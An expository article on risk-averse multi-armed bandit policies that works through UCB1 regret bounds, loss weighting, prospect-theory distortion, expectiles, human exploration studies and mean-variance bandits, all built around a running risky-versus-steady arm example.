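# Bandit policies that guard against losses: how they choose arms and what the protection costs in regret

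## The bandit problem, upper confidence bounds and regret

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs are unknown at the start and can be learned only by trying them. The options are called arms because the problem resembles choosing among slot machines, known in American slang as "one-armed bandits". In each round, the player pulls one arm and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution, but does not see what rewards the other arms would have given. A policy is a rule that picks the next arm from the rewards seen so far, and the horizon, T, is the number of rounds.

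Thompson raised the problem in 1933 for clinical trials, where the arms are treatments and the rounds are patients, and Robbins gave it its modern form in 1952 (Ren and Zhang, *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2024). *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes later uses, including placing advertisements, designing web pages and routing packets through a network.

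Bandit problems involve a conflict between exploration and exploitation. Each pull both earns a reward and gives information, but the arm that gives the most information is often not the one that seems to give the highest reward. A policy that always plays the arm with the best average so far can drop the best arm after one unlucky draw and never return to it, while a policy that keeps testing every arm at a constant rate continues to use a fixed share of its rounds on worse arms.

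Most bandit research judges a policy by its average reward. Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2022), in *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, argue that in medicine and investment the average leaves out much of what matters. In their example, someone with an important meeting downtown may prefer a route that takes slightly longer on average but whose travel time varies little. Policies that guard against losses apply this kind of preference when choosing arms, which usually lowers their average reward.

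### A risky arm and a steady arm

Two arms are enough to show the conflict.

| | Risky arm | Steady arm |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff with probability 0.9 | +2 | +1 |
| Payoff with probability 0.1 | −8 | −1 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Variance | 9 | 0.36 |

The risky arm's mean is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1.0, which exceeds the steady arm's mean by a gap of 0.2. Over 100 rounds the risky arm brings in 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 30. The steady arm brings in 80, with a standard deviation of 6. The policy starts without any of these figures, though it may be given that every reward lies between −8 and +2, a range of width 10.

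### The UCB1 rule

Upper confidence bound (UCB) policies handle the conflict through optimism. For each arm, the policy computes the highest mean that is still plausible given the data, then plays the arm with the largest value. It may therefore choose an arm because its average is high, or because it has been tried so seldom that its true mean might be high.

Lai and Robbins introduced the idea in 1985. The version that most later work takes as its baseline is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. After one pull of each arm, UCB1 plays the arm with the largest index

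estimated mean + b √(2 ln t / N),

where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the policy has pulled that arm, and b is the width of the reward range. Auer and colleagues worked with rewards between 0 and 1, so that b = 1; Izri, Groz and Maniu (2026), in *UCB-min*, state the rule for a general b. The second term is the exploration bonus. It shrinks as an arm collects pulls and grows slowly with ln t while the arm lies idle, so an arm with a bad early record always gets another trial in the end.

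Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the policy has pulled the risky arm 600 times, with an average of 0.90, and the steady arm 400 times, with an average of 0.82. The risky arm's bonus is 10 × √(13.8 / 600) = 1.52, which gives an index of 2.42. The steady arm's bonus is 10 × √(13.8 / 400) = 1.86, which gives an index of 2.68. UCB1 therefore plays the steady arm, even though its average is lower. If both averages stayed the same, UCB1 would keep playing the steady arm until it had about 540 pulls, after which the risky arm's index would again be larger.

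The index has no separate penalty for severe losses, so a payoff of −8 affects it only through the arm's average. Some variants, such as the UCB-V rule that Izri and colleagues describe, also estimate each arm's variance, but they use it to set the width of the confidence interval. Under UCB-V, a high variance makes an arm's bonus larger, so the policy tries a volatile arm more often. That is sensible for finding the highest mean, but a cautious policy would try such an arm less often.

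### Mean regret

Mean regret is the expected reward that a policy loses by not always playing the arm with the highest mean. It has a simple form:

mean regret after T rounds = sum over arms of (gap × expected number of pulls).

In the example each pull of the steady arm adds 0.2 and each pull of the risky arm adds nothing, even when it pays −8. A policy that has pulled the steady arm 50 times has a mean regret of 10, whatever the draws were. (Best-arm identification, a separate task, makes no charge for rewards lost on the way to naming the best arm.)

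One could instead compare the policy with whichever arm happened to give the most reward in the actual run. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer to compare means, partly because chance alone changes the totals by an amount of order √T, which would hide the much smaller losses from choosing badly.

### Why regret grows as log T on a fixed problem

Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's mean regret on any one problem grows no faster than the logarithm of the horizon. UCB1 pulls a worse arm only if an arm's average differs from its true mean by more than the bonus, or if the worse arm's bonus still exceeds half the gap. Errors larger than the bonus are rare enough to add only a constant number of pulls, however many rounds are played. The worse arm's bonus is no more than half the gap once that arm has been pulled 8b² ln T / gap² times. Multiplying the number of pulls by the gap gives a mean regret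 of at most 8b² ln T / gap for that arm, plus a constant.

For the running example this guarantee is 4,000 ln T, which is very loose. At 10,000 rounds it is almost 37,000, yet even a policy that never pulled the risky arm would have a regret of only 2,000. The bound stays above the largest possible regret until about 250,000 rounds have passed. UCB1 does better than its guarantee. With the true means in place of the averages, the two indices balance when the steady arm has had about 3,450 of the first 10,000 pulls, which gives a mean regret of 690. After a million rounds the steady arm has had about 43,000 pulls, or 4 per cent, and mean regret is about 8,600. So UCB1 does settle on the risky arm, though slowly, and from then on it takes a loss of 8 in one round of ten.

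Much of the delay comes from the wide range of possible rewards. UCB1's bonus has to cover any distribution between −8 and +2, even though the steady arm, which it must rule out, hardly varies. UCB-V takes this low variance into account, and Izri and colleagues give its guarantee as 10 × (variance / gap + 2b) × ln T, or 218 ln T here.

No reasonable policy can escape logarithmic growth altogether. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, as T grows,

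mean regret / ln T ≥ sum over worse arms of gap / KL(arm, best arm),

up to an error that vanishes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how fast data from one distribution rule out another. The result covers only policies whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem in the class. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, explain the condition as a way to exclude policies that over-specialise. "Always play the risky arm" has zero regret in the example, but it fails badly as soon as the payoffs of the two arms change places.

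The proof that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi present relies on two problems that the policy cannot tell apart. In the running example, the second problem replaces the steady arm with a rival that pays +1 with probability 0.9, −1 with probability 1/30 and +2 with probability 1/15. The rival's mean is 1.0, equal to the risky arm's, so any slight increase would make it the best arm. After N pulls of the true steady arm, the typical record is about e^(−0.11N) times as likely under the rival as under the true arm. A policy that gives up on the arm too early would lose reward in every remaining round if the rival were the real one. To keep that risk small over T rounds, this ratio has to fall to about 1/T, which takes ln T / 0.11, or roughly 9 ln T, pulls.

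The rival here is the closest alternative among all distributions between −8 and +2, as in the bound that Garivier, Hadiji and colleagues (2018) state in *KL-UCB-switch* for a policy that knows only the range. Under this bound, the least possible regret in the example is about 1.8 ln T for long horizons, or about 17 at 10,000 rounds. UCB1 therefore has the right order of growth but a poor constant. For rewards between 0 and 1, Ren and Zhang compare the factor of 8 in the original guarantee with a best possible 1/2, and they credit Bubeck with proving in 2010 that a smaller exploration bonus brings the factor arbitrarily close to 1/2.

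### Why it grows as √T in the worst case

The logarithmic bounds describe how regret grows on one fixed problem as the horizon increases. The gap is in their denominator, so they become useless as it approaches zero. Worst-case regret is the policy's highest regret on any problem at a given horizon.

A very large gap adds little regret because a policy detects it quickly, and a tiny gap adds little because the loss can never exceed gap × T. Regret is largest for gaps in between. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) derives the worst case for a UCB rule by splitting the arms at a threshold gap and applying the tighter of two limits on each side. The limits, gap × T and a multiple of ln T / gap, are equal when the gap is about √(ln T / T), which gives regret of order √(T ln T).

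The hardest case for any policy is similar. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) illustrates it with K arms that each pay 1 with probability one half, except for one whose probability is higher by √(K/T), where T is the number of rounds. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the better arm pays 1 in 51.4 per cent of pulls. Telling it from a fair coin takes about 1/gap², or 5,000, pulls, which is half the horizon. For rewards between 0 and 1, Garivier and colleagues quote a lower bound on worst-case regret of √(KT)/20 when T is at least K, and their policy attains both this order and the Lai-Robbins constant. UCB1 misses the worst-case order by only a factor of √(ln T).

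Small gaps matter in practice too. In *Conformal Bandits*, Cuonzo and Deliu (2026) ran UCB1 for 2,000 rounds on three arms whose rewards had a standard deviation of 0.1, with gaps between 0.01 and 0.1. They report that regret grew roughly linearly, with no sign yet of logarithmic growth. The running example also has a small gap, one fifteenth of the risky arm's standard deviation, so it takes 225 pulls of that arm to bring the standard error of its average down to 0.2, the size of the gap.

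### Where protection can enter

A policy can rank arms by a score that penalizes large or frequent losses instead of by their means. It can also base its choices on the running total of rewards, avoiding a risky arm when one bad draw would take the total below a floor. Or it can explore more than the best average performance requires, so that an unlucky start is less likely to leave it on the wrong arm for the rest of the run.

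A new score also changes which arm counts as best, and so changes the regret. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) measures a policy against the arm with the best trade-off between risk and return. *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2014) defines regret for any risk measure that stays fixed throughout. Risk regret is the shortfall from the best arm under such a criterion. If a loss counts double, for instance, the risky arm scores 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 16 = 0.2 and the steady arm scores 0.7, so the steady arm now leads by 0.5.

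A policy that correctly settles on the steady arm under this criterion loses 0.2 of mean reward in every round. Its mean regret therefore grows linearly in T, and better exploration can't change that, because the policy has already found the best arm under the criterion. UCB1 has the reverse problem, since its mean regret flattens out while its risk regret grows by 0.5 with every pull of the risky arm. The totals after a million rounds are roughly as follows.

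| | Mean regret | Risk regret, losses counted double |
|---|---|---|
| Always the steady arm | 200,000 | 0 |
| UCB1 | 8,600 | 480,000 |

Either policy can look much worse than the other, depending on the criterion, so every comparison between a protected policy and UCB must name the criterion it uses. The conflict disappears only when the same arm is best under both criteria. Some earlier work on risk-averse bandits assumed this, according to *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, but the assumption fails for the risky and the steady arm.

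## Weighting losses more than gains in an arm's score

The simplest way to make a bandit policy guard against losses is to count each loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. The policy multiplies every negative payoff by a loss weight, λ, leaves positive payoffs as they are, and runs UCB1 on the adjusted payoffs. When λ = 1, the policy is ordinary UCB1.

An arm's score is then the mean of its weighted payoffs. For the two arms of the running example the scores are

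risky arm: 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8λ = 1.8 − 0.8λ

steady arm: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × λ = 0.9 − 0.1λ.

The two scores are equal at λ = 9/7, or about 1.29. The risky arm scores higher below that weight, and the steady arm scores higher above it. At λ = 2, the risky arm scores 0.2 and the steady arm 0.7, as before.

A weight below 9/7 gives no lasting protection. At λ = 1.2 the policy still settles on the risky arm, which loses 8 in one round of ten, just as plain UCB1 does. It takes longer to do so because the gap between the arms has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.06.

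### What the weight does to learning

The logarithmic guarantee still holds for the weighted score, because the proof by Auer and colleagues requires only that payoffs come from a fixed distribution with a known range. Weighted payoffs meet this condition, with a range here from −8λ to +2. Risk regret in weighted units is therefore at most 8 × (range² / gap) × ln T, plus a constant, where both the range and the gap now depend on λ.

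| Loss weight λ | Best arm | Gap | Width of range | Range² / gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | risky | 0.2 | 10 | 500 |
| 1.2 | risky | 0.06 | 11.6 | about 2,240 |
| 1.3 | steady | 0.01 | 12.4 | about 15,400 |
| 2 | steady | 0.5 | 18 | 648 |
| 10 | steady | 6.1 | 82 | about 1,100 |

Learning which arm is better is hardest near the point of indifference, where the two scores are almost equal, but mistakes also matter least there. At λ = 1.3, a policy that played the wrong arm in every one of 10,000 rounds would lose only 100 weighted units.

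The rise between λ = 2 and λ = 10 comes from the units, since each loss counts ten times at λ = 10. But the upper bound on the number of pulls of the worse arm, 8 × range² / gap² × ln T, falls from 20,000 ln T at λ = 1 to about 10,400 ln T at λ = 2 and about 1,450 ln T at λ = 10. In this example, a heavier weight on losses makes the arms easier to tell apart because they differ most in the size of their losses.

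As with plain UCB1, the guarantee is loose, and replacing the averages with the true scores gives a better estimate of what happens. The two policies compare roughly as follows over 10,000 rounds.

| | UCB1 | UCB1 with losses doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls of the risky arm | 6,550 | 2,960 |
| Expected number of −8 payoffs | 655 | 296 |
| Mean regret | 690 | 1,410 |
| Risk regret, losses counted double | 3,280 | 1,480 |

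Moving a pull from the risky arm to the steady arm lowers its mean reward by 0.2 and removes a one-in-ten chance of losing 8. The policy therefore gives up an average of 2 units of reward for each loss of 8 it avoids. This ratio depends only on the arms, and the loss weight determines whether the policy chooses the steady arm.

### Where losses begin

A loss weight needs a reference point, the payoff below which an outcome counts as a loss. The example sets it at zero, and other choices can reverse the result. If every payoff were 8 higher, neither arm would ever make a loss, so the policy would settle on the risky arm at any λ.

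A high reference point has the same effect. Suppose the policy counts anything below +2 as a loss. The steady arm then always falls short, by 1 or by 3, and scores −1.2λ. The risky arm falls short only when it pays −8, which is 10 below the target, and it scores −λ. The risky arm therefore leads by 0.2λ, however large the weight is. The choice still changes at λ = 9/7 only for reference points between −1 and +1.

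### Loss weighting and pessimism about uncertainty

Loss weighting is different from pessimism about uncertainty, though the two are easy to confuse. A pessimistic policy subtracts a confidence term where UCB1 adds one. It scores each arm by its lowest plausible mean, the lower confidence bound estimated mean − b √(2 ln t / N), and plays the arm with the highest score.

In the running example, the first pull of the risky arm then decides the whole run. Suppose it returns −8. The risky arm's lower bound is −8 minus a wide margin, so the policy plays the steady arm, whose margin narrows with each pull. The risky arm gets no new pulls, so its margin widens slowly with ln t. The steady arm's bound therefore stays higher forever, and the policy never pulls the risky arm again, so it gets no evidence that the −8 was bad luck.

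This happens in one run in ten, and the policy then loses 0.2 in every remaining round. Its mean regret therefore grows linearly, at about 0.1 × 0.2 × T, or 0.02T. Over a million rounds that is 20,000, against about 8,600 for UCB1. Over 10,000 rounds the pessimistic policy does better on average, with 200 against 690, because UCB1 pulls the steady arm so often early on. But nearly all of the pessimistic policy's regret comes from the one run in ten that loses about 2,000, while the other nine lose almost nothing.

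Pessimism also fails to protect against losses. If the first pull of the risky arm pays +2, which happens in nine runs out of ten, the same mechanism makes the policy keep choosing the risky arm. The steady arm's margin stays wide because it has been pulled only once, and no later streak of −8 payoffs brings the risky arm's bound below the steady arm's. The policy then loses 8 in one round out of ten for as long as it plays.

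A confidence margin reflects uncertainty about an arm's mean and shrinks as data arrive, whereas a loss weight reflects an aversion to losses themselves and still applies when the payoff distribution is known exactly. A protected policy can therefore be cautious about losses and still optimistic about arms it has seldom tried. This can be harder to see in papers that minimize costs, because their optimistic index is the estimate minus the margin.

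### Prospect theory

Multiplying losses by a constant is one part of prospect theory, the account of human choice under risk that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. The theory modifies the ordinary mean in two other ways, and each can change which arm the policy chooses.

The first is a curved value function. A gain of x counts as x^a and a loss of x as λx^a, with a no larger than 1, so each additional unit matters no more than the one before. Curvature weakens the protection. With a = 0.5, a loss of 8 counts only 2.8 times as much as a loss of 1, and the choice in the running example changes at λ = 2.04 instead of 1.29, so a policy that counts losses double still narrowly chooses the risky arm.

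Prospect theory also distorts probabilities. A weight function w raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. A common form is

w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η), with η = 0.61,

which turns a probability of 0.1 into 0.186 and one of 0.9 into 0.712. With no loss weight and no curvature, the risky arm is then worth 2 × 0.712 − 8 × 0.186 = −0.07 and the steady arm 0.712 − 0.186 = 0.53. Distortion alone is enough to make the steady arm best.

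This weighting is unreliable protection, though, because it gives extra weight to rare gains as well as rare losses. *Weighted bandits* (Gopalan, Prashanth and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an arm that pays $1 million with probability one in a million and another that pays $1,000 with probability one in a thousand. Both have a mean of $1. People usually prefer the first arm when the amounts are gains and the second when they are losses, and a weight function of this shape can reproduce both preferences.

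### The W-UCB algorithm

To learn an arm's distorted value, a policy has to estimate the whole payoff distribution, because the average reward reflects the payoffs' true frequencies and the score uses distorted ones. The W-UCB algorithm of Gopalan and colleagues does this by sorting an arm's past payoffs and weighting each one by the step in w at its rank. If ten pulls of the risky arm have produced nine payoffs of +2 and one of −8, its estimated value is −0.07. With eight of +2 and two of −8, the estimate falls to −0.87.

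W-UCB then adds an exploration bonus, as UCB1 does. (The paper minimizes costs, so there the bonus is subtracted.) The bonus rests on the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed cumulative frequencies can lie from the true ones at any point. The remaining step is to convert an error in the frequencies into an error in the score, and its size depends on how steep w is. Gopalan and colleagues assume that |w(x) − w(y)| ≤ L |x − y|^h for all x and y, where L is a constant and the exponent h is at most 1. The bonus after N pulls of an arm is

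L M (3 ln t / 2N)^(h/2),

where M is a limit on the size of the payoffs. For h = 1 it shrinks like 1/√N, as in UCB1. The curve with η = 0.61 is much steeper near probabilities of 0 and 1, where h can be no larger than 0.61. Halving the bonus then takes almost ten times as many pulls, instead of four times as many.

The regret guarantee shows the same slowdown. Each worse arm adds at most

(3/2) (2LM)^(2/h) ln T / gap^(2/h − 1),

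plus a constant. For h = 1 the gap enters as 1/gap, as it does for UCB1. For h = 0.61 it enters as 1/gap^2.28, and worst-case regret grows about as fast as T^0.7 instead of T^0.5, apart from logarithmic factors. At 10,000 rounds these powers are about 600 and 100.

Gopalan and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on h, M and the gap. For any policy whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T, there is a weight function and a set of arms on which the policy can do no better than this bound, up to a constant factor. Their proof uses arms that give a reward with probability close to one half, and a weight function that is infinitely steep at one half. The curves that psychologists fit to human choices are steep only at the two ends, so the result does not show that regret must be this large for those curves.

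The paper's simulations compare W-UCB with UCB, which ignores the distortion. In one problem, the first arm costs $50 with probability 0.1 and the second costs $7 for certain. The first is cheaper on average, at $5, but its distorted cost is higher than $7. (Gopalan and colleagues give it as $10.55, though their formula yields about $9.32.) Over 100 runs, UCB settled on the first arm and its distorted regret grew linearly, while W-UCB had much lower regret. This is expected when average cost and distorted cost favor different arms, and it is little evidence of how often that happens in practice.

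A second set of simulations, on choosing routes through a road network, shows that distortion can increase risk. On a grid of nine junctions, the distorted criterion selected a route that included a detour and had an average delay of 57.9, which is 12 per cent longer than the 51.7 for the route that the mean selected. Gopalan and colleagues suggest that the longer route also had more variable delays, so the weight function exaggerated the small chance of a very quick trip.

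### When distortion adds almost nothing to the cost of learning

The slow rates apply when the policy knows nothing about the shape of each arm's distribution. Gopalan and colleagues consider rewards that are an unknown mean plus noise whose distribution the policy knows. They show that raising the mean by c then changes the distorted value by at most 2c for any weight function. An accurate estimate of the mean therefore gives an accurate estimate of the distorted value, even when the weight function is steep. They apply this to linear bandits, in which an arm's mean is a linear function of known features, and obtain regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

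*Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits* (Dey, Bhore and Ghosh, 2026) extended the result to continuous sets of actions and much more general reward functions. Its policy keeps a set of reward functions that fit the data. For each action, it computes the highest distorted value that any function in the set gives, then plays the action with the highest result. The policy's regret has the same order as that of the corresponding policy for the plain mean. In the kernel version, a similarity function specifies how much a reward from one action reveals about nearby actions. Regret is of order √(Tγ), up to logarithmic factors, where γ measures how much T observations can reveal about the reward function. If the policy must also learn the noise distribution, the regret has a further term.

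Dey and colleagues report that the added sensitivity to risk does not raise the order of regret, where regret is measured against the best action under the distorted criterion. Average reward still falls, as their example shows. A safe health policy saves 200 lives, and a risky one saves 600 with probability 0.35 and none otherwise, for an average of 210. With η = 0.5, the risky policy has a distorted value of about 182, so a bandit algorithm that learned this criterion perfectly would choose the safe policy and save 10 fewer lives on average each time.

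### Expectiles

The mean of a payoff distribution is the number with the smallest average squared distance from the payoffs. The p-expectile is the number that minimizes this average when squared distances are multiplied by p for payoffs above it and by 1 − p for payoffs below it. Setting p = 0.5 gives the mean, and smaller values of p give a more cautious score.

Expectiles have a close connection with loss weights. The p-expectile is the reference point at which an arm's average shortfall, multiplied by λ = (1 − p)/p, exactly balances its average excess. Counting losses double thus corresponds to p = 1/3. In the running example the two scores become

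risky arm: (1.8 − 0.8λ) / (0.9 + 0.1λ)

steady arm: (0.9 − 0.1λ) / (0.9 + 0.1λ).

These are the earlier scores divided by a common factor, so the choice again changes at λ = 9/7, or p = 0.4375. The 10 per cent expectile, with λ = 9, is −3 for the risky arm and 0 for the steady arm. But expectiles need no outside reference point, because each arm has its own. Adding 8 to every payoff adds 8 to every expectile and leaves the order of the arms unchanged.

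Saux and Maillard (2023), in *Risk-aware linear bandits with convex loss*, built a UCB policy for expectiles in which each action's features determine its score. In every round, the policy fits a linear formula to all past rewards by minimizing unequally weighted squared errors. It then adds an exploration bonus to each action's estimated score and plays the action with the highest total. Regret against the best expectile is of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor, as it is for the mean.

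Caution raises the constant in this bound, which contains the factor κ/√m. Here m is twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, and κ is the larger of the two divided by the smaller. The factor is 1 for the mean (p = 1/2), about 2.4 for p = 1/3 and about 20 for p = 0.1. Saux and Maillard also give a variant with √κ in place of κ, which reduces the factor for p = 0.1 to about 6.7. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that regret grows this much, but an increase makes sense because a very low expectile depends mainly on rare bad payoffs, and the policy needs many pulls to see enough of them.

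The experiments used a two-armed problem with the 10 per cent expectile, in 500 runs of 1,500 rounds each, with settings chosen so that the mean and the expectile favored different arms. A standard linear UCB policy accumulated expectile regret at a constant rate, while regret under the new policy flattened out. The new policy's main practical drawback was computing time. It took 815 seconds on average, against 37 for the standard policy, because it solves a new optimization problem in every round. A version that updates its estimates with occasional gradient steps took 60 seconds but had slightly higher regret.

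### A reference point for the running total

All the rules so far score each pull separately. A person may instead care whether the total reward is above or below a reference point, and this changes the best policy.

In *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits*, Chen, Epstein and Zhang (2022) study a player whose utility depends on the total payoff divided by the square root of the horizon. All arms have the same mean payoff, set to zero, and differ only in how much their payoffs vary. The player is cautious above the reference point, seeks risk below it, and feels a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

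With the reference point at zero and a long horizon, the best policy is to play the most variable arm whenever the total is at or below zero and the least variable arm whenever it is above. Arms of intermediate variability are never needed. The most variable arm offers the best chance of recovering from a loss, and the least variable arm preserves a gain. The player keeps switching even when it knows every arm's distribution, so the switching has nothing to do with learning.

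When both arms have a mean of zero and the standard deviations of the running example, 3 and 0.6, the player uses the more variable arm in one round of six in the long run. After 10,000 rounds, the player has an overall gain with probability 5/6, averaging 48, or an overall loss with probability 1/6, averaging 239. The mean total is still zero. Switching between the arms makes an overall loss less likely but much larger when it happens, so this kind of loss aversion cannot be relied on to prevent severe losses.

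The result depends on a restrictive assumption. The degree of loss aversion has to match the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is 5 in this case. Equal means also remove the usual reason for exploring. The risky and steady arms have different means, so the theorem does not say how a player should choose between them. (A player who must stop when the money runs out has a separate reason to fear losses, which comes from the danger of ruin and needs no special utility function.)

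The reference point also affects whether the player wants to take part. Chen and colleagues find that a player with a reference point above zero strictly prefers the gamble to a certain payoff of zero, because the certain payoff counts as a loss. A high reference point therefore encourages risk here, as it did when the policy counted every payoff below +2 as a loss.

### Loss aversion in repeated stopping problems

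The reference point can also move within a single round. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Harada, Kawase and Sumita (2026) consider a player who sees n candidates one after another, each with a value between 0 and 1, and must accept or reject each immediately. The reference point is the best value seen so far. A player who accepts a worse candidate receives its value minus k times the shortfall from the reference point, where k = 0 means no loss aversion. With k = 2, a player who rejects a candidate worth 0.8, the best so far, and later accepts one worth 0.5 receives 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.1. The player faces the same unknown distributions in each of T rounds and learns from the values seen.

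A better early candidate can make this player worse off. Suppose the first candidate is worthless and the second is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. Waiting then yields 0.5 on average. If the first candidate's value rises to 0.2, waiting yields only 0.3 with k = 2, because a worthless second candidate now counts as a loss. Accepting the first yields 0.2, so the value of the player's best option falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

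This undermines the usual optimistic approach of assuming that every unknown candidate is as good as the data allow. The policy of Harada and colleagues works backwards from the last candidate. At each step it uses the plausible distribution that gives the highest expected utility, even if it does not have the highest values. Its regret is at most of order √((1 + k)nT) + (1 + k)n, up to logarithmic factors.

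The main term is proportional to √(1 + k), so raising k from 0 to 3 doubles it. This rate holds because the player can always accept the first candidate and avoid any loss. The best policy therefore has an average utility of at least zero, and large losses must be rare under it, which limits the variance. An analysis based only on the range of utilities, from −k to 1, would make the main term proportional to 1 + k, and the same increase in k would quadruple it.

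For two candidates, Harada and colleagues prove that no policy can improve on this dependence. They construct two problems such that, when T is at least k + 2, every policy has regret of at least (1/48) × √((k + 2)T) on one of them. The bound holds even if the player sees both values at the end of every round. Loss aversion therefore makes learning harder here for any policy, however well designed.

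### Do people explore less when losses threaten?

Loss aversion came into these models from psychology. Experiments mostly find that people explore more when they face losses, although loss aversion might suggest they would explore less.

Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise*, analyzed the choices of 198 people. Each person worked through 12 problems, choosing 100 times per problem between a certain payoff and a risky one and seeing only the result of the chosen option. Four problems involved only gains, four only losses and four a mixture. The researchers measured exploration by how often people switched between the two options. Sixty-three per cent of participants switched more often under losses, and 35 per cent switched more often under gains. The difference was largest in the early choices and reversed at around the 62nd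 choice.

The extra switching did not come from weighting losses more. When Lejarraga and Hertwig fitted learning models to each person's choices, the average loss weight λ was 0.88 in one model and 0.98 in another, though it varied greatly between people. The choices fitted a simpler rule much better, in which people tend to repeat a choice that paid at least as much as the one before and switch after one that paid less. Switching is also an imperfect measure of exploration, since someone who switches after every disappointment may not be seeking information.

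Krueger, Wilson and Cohen (2017) separated these motives in *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses*. They analyzed data from 34 people who played 320 short games with two slot machines. Half the games involved gains and half involved losses. The experimenters dictated the first four choices in each game, so in some games the player had seen one machine three times and the other only once. The player then had either one free choice or six. Players can use what they learn from a choice only if they have more choices left, so a stronger preference for the less familiar machine in the longer games than in the shorter ones indicates a search for information.

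This preference and the tendency to choose more randomly in the longer games were both as strong under losses as under gains. Under losses, however, people also favoured the less familiar machine when they had only one choice left and could not use what they learned. Krueger and colleagues found that prospect theory explained this bias less well than the idea that people were too optimistic about unknown options under losses and too pessimistic about them under gains.

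A task closer to a standard bandit problem gave a similar result. *Framing the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-Off* (Danwitz, Hosch and von Helversen, 2024) reports on 62 people, after exclusions, who chose among ten options in six blocks of 70 trials. Average payoffs were around +50 points in two blocks, 0 in two and −50 in two. People switched between options more in the loss blocks than in the others.

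The researchers had first simulated loss-averse players, who switched less in the loss blocks. That prediction depends on how the simulated players chose. When every payoff is a loss, λ multiplies all of them and cannot change which option is best. UCB1 would make the same choices at any λ, since its bonus grows in proportion to the payoff range. The simulated players chose at random, with probabilities that favored higher scores. A larger λ widened the differences between scores, which made their choices less random. The experiment therefore counts against this model more than against loss aversion in general.

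Expectations again explain part of the result. People overestimated the options they had not tried in the loss blocks and underestimated them in the gain blocks. Danwitz and colleagues reproduced the main pattern in their simulation when they built in errors of 15 points in these directions. But expectations alone do not explain why the increase in switching between options from gain blocks to loss blocks was larger among people who were more loss-averse in a separate coin-toss task, with a correlation of 0.31. Lejarraga and Hertwig had found no such link between exploration and loss aversion. Results also varied across experiments. In a 2023 study by Chin and others, cited by Danwitz and colleagues, people explored less while trying to avoid possible losses, but more once losses had begun.

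## Penalising variability: mean-variance bandits

A policy can also guard against losses by preferring arms whose payoffs vary little. Markowitz introduced the standard way of weighing variability against average return in 1952, for choosing investment portfolios. For an arm in a bandit problem it gives the score

mean-variance = variance − ρ × mean,

and the best arm is the one with the lowest score. The risk tolerance ρ determines how far a higher mean makes up for a higher variance. At ρ = 0 only the variance counts, and as ρ grows the ranking approaches that of the plain mean. In the running example the scores are

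risky arm: 9 − ρ

steady arm: 0.36 − 0.8ρ.

The two scores are equal at ρ = 43.2. The steady arm is better below that value and the risky arm is better above it, so a larger ρ gives less protection, whereas a larger loss weight λ gives more. At ρ = 10, the value used in the calculations below, the scores are −1 and −7.64, so the steady arm is better by 6.64.

Unlike a loss weight, this score needs no reference point. Adding 8 to every payoff changes neither the variances nor the difference between the means, so the choice still changes at ρ = 43.2. But the score depends on the size of the stakes. If every payoff doubles, the means double and the variances quadruple, so the choice changes at ρ = 86.4. Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, regard this as realistic, because people lean towards safer options when the stakes are high.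 However, a ρ chosen for one range of payoffs is wrong for another.

### How MV-LCB chooses an arm

Sani, Lazaric and Munos brought this score to bandit problems in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*. Their policy, MV-LCB (mean-variance lower confidence bound), adapts UCB1. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and, in its basic form, a known horizon. In each round it computes the average and the variance of every arm's past payoffs, then plays the arm with the lowest index

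estimated variance − ρ × estimated mean − (5 + ρ) √(ln T / N),

where N is again the number of times the policy has pulled that arm. The factor 5 + ρ allows for errors in both estimates: the 5 covers the variance and the ρ covers the mean.

This lower bound is optimistic, unlike a lower bound on an arm's mean. Lower mean-variance is better, so subtracting the margin gives the best value the arm could plausibly have.

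Adding 8 to each payoff in the running example and dividing by 10 puts the rewards between 0 and 1. The tolerance of 10 becomes 1, and the gap of 6.64 becomes 0.0664. Suppose the horizon is 10,000, the policy has pulled the risky arm 400 times and the steady arm 600 times, and its estimates are exact. The risky arm's index is −0.81 − 0.91 = −1.72, and the steady arm's is −0.88 − 0.74 = −1.62. MV-LCB therefore plays the risky arm, although the steady arm has the better estimate.

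### Two sources of regret

Sani and colleagues judge a policy by the average and variance of the rewards it collects during a run. A policy can do well on this measure even if its total reward varies widely between runs. Under this measure, regret depends on more than the number of wrong pulls, because switching between arms also adds variability.

Take two arms whose means differ by d, and let p be the share of pulls that go to the worse arm. Apart from sampling error, the rewards in the run have

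mean = (1 − p) × best arm's mean + p × worse arm's mean

variance = (1 − p) × best arm's variance + p × worse arm's variance + p(1 − p)d².

Combining these into a mean-variance score and subtracting the best arm's score leaves

regret per round = p × gap + p(1 − p)d².

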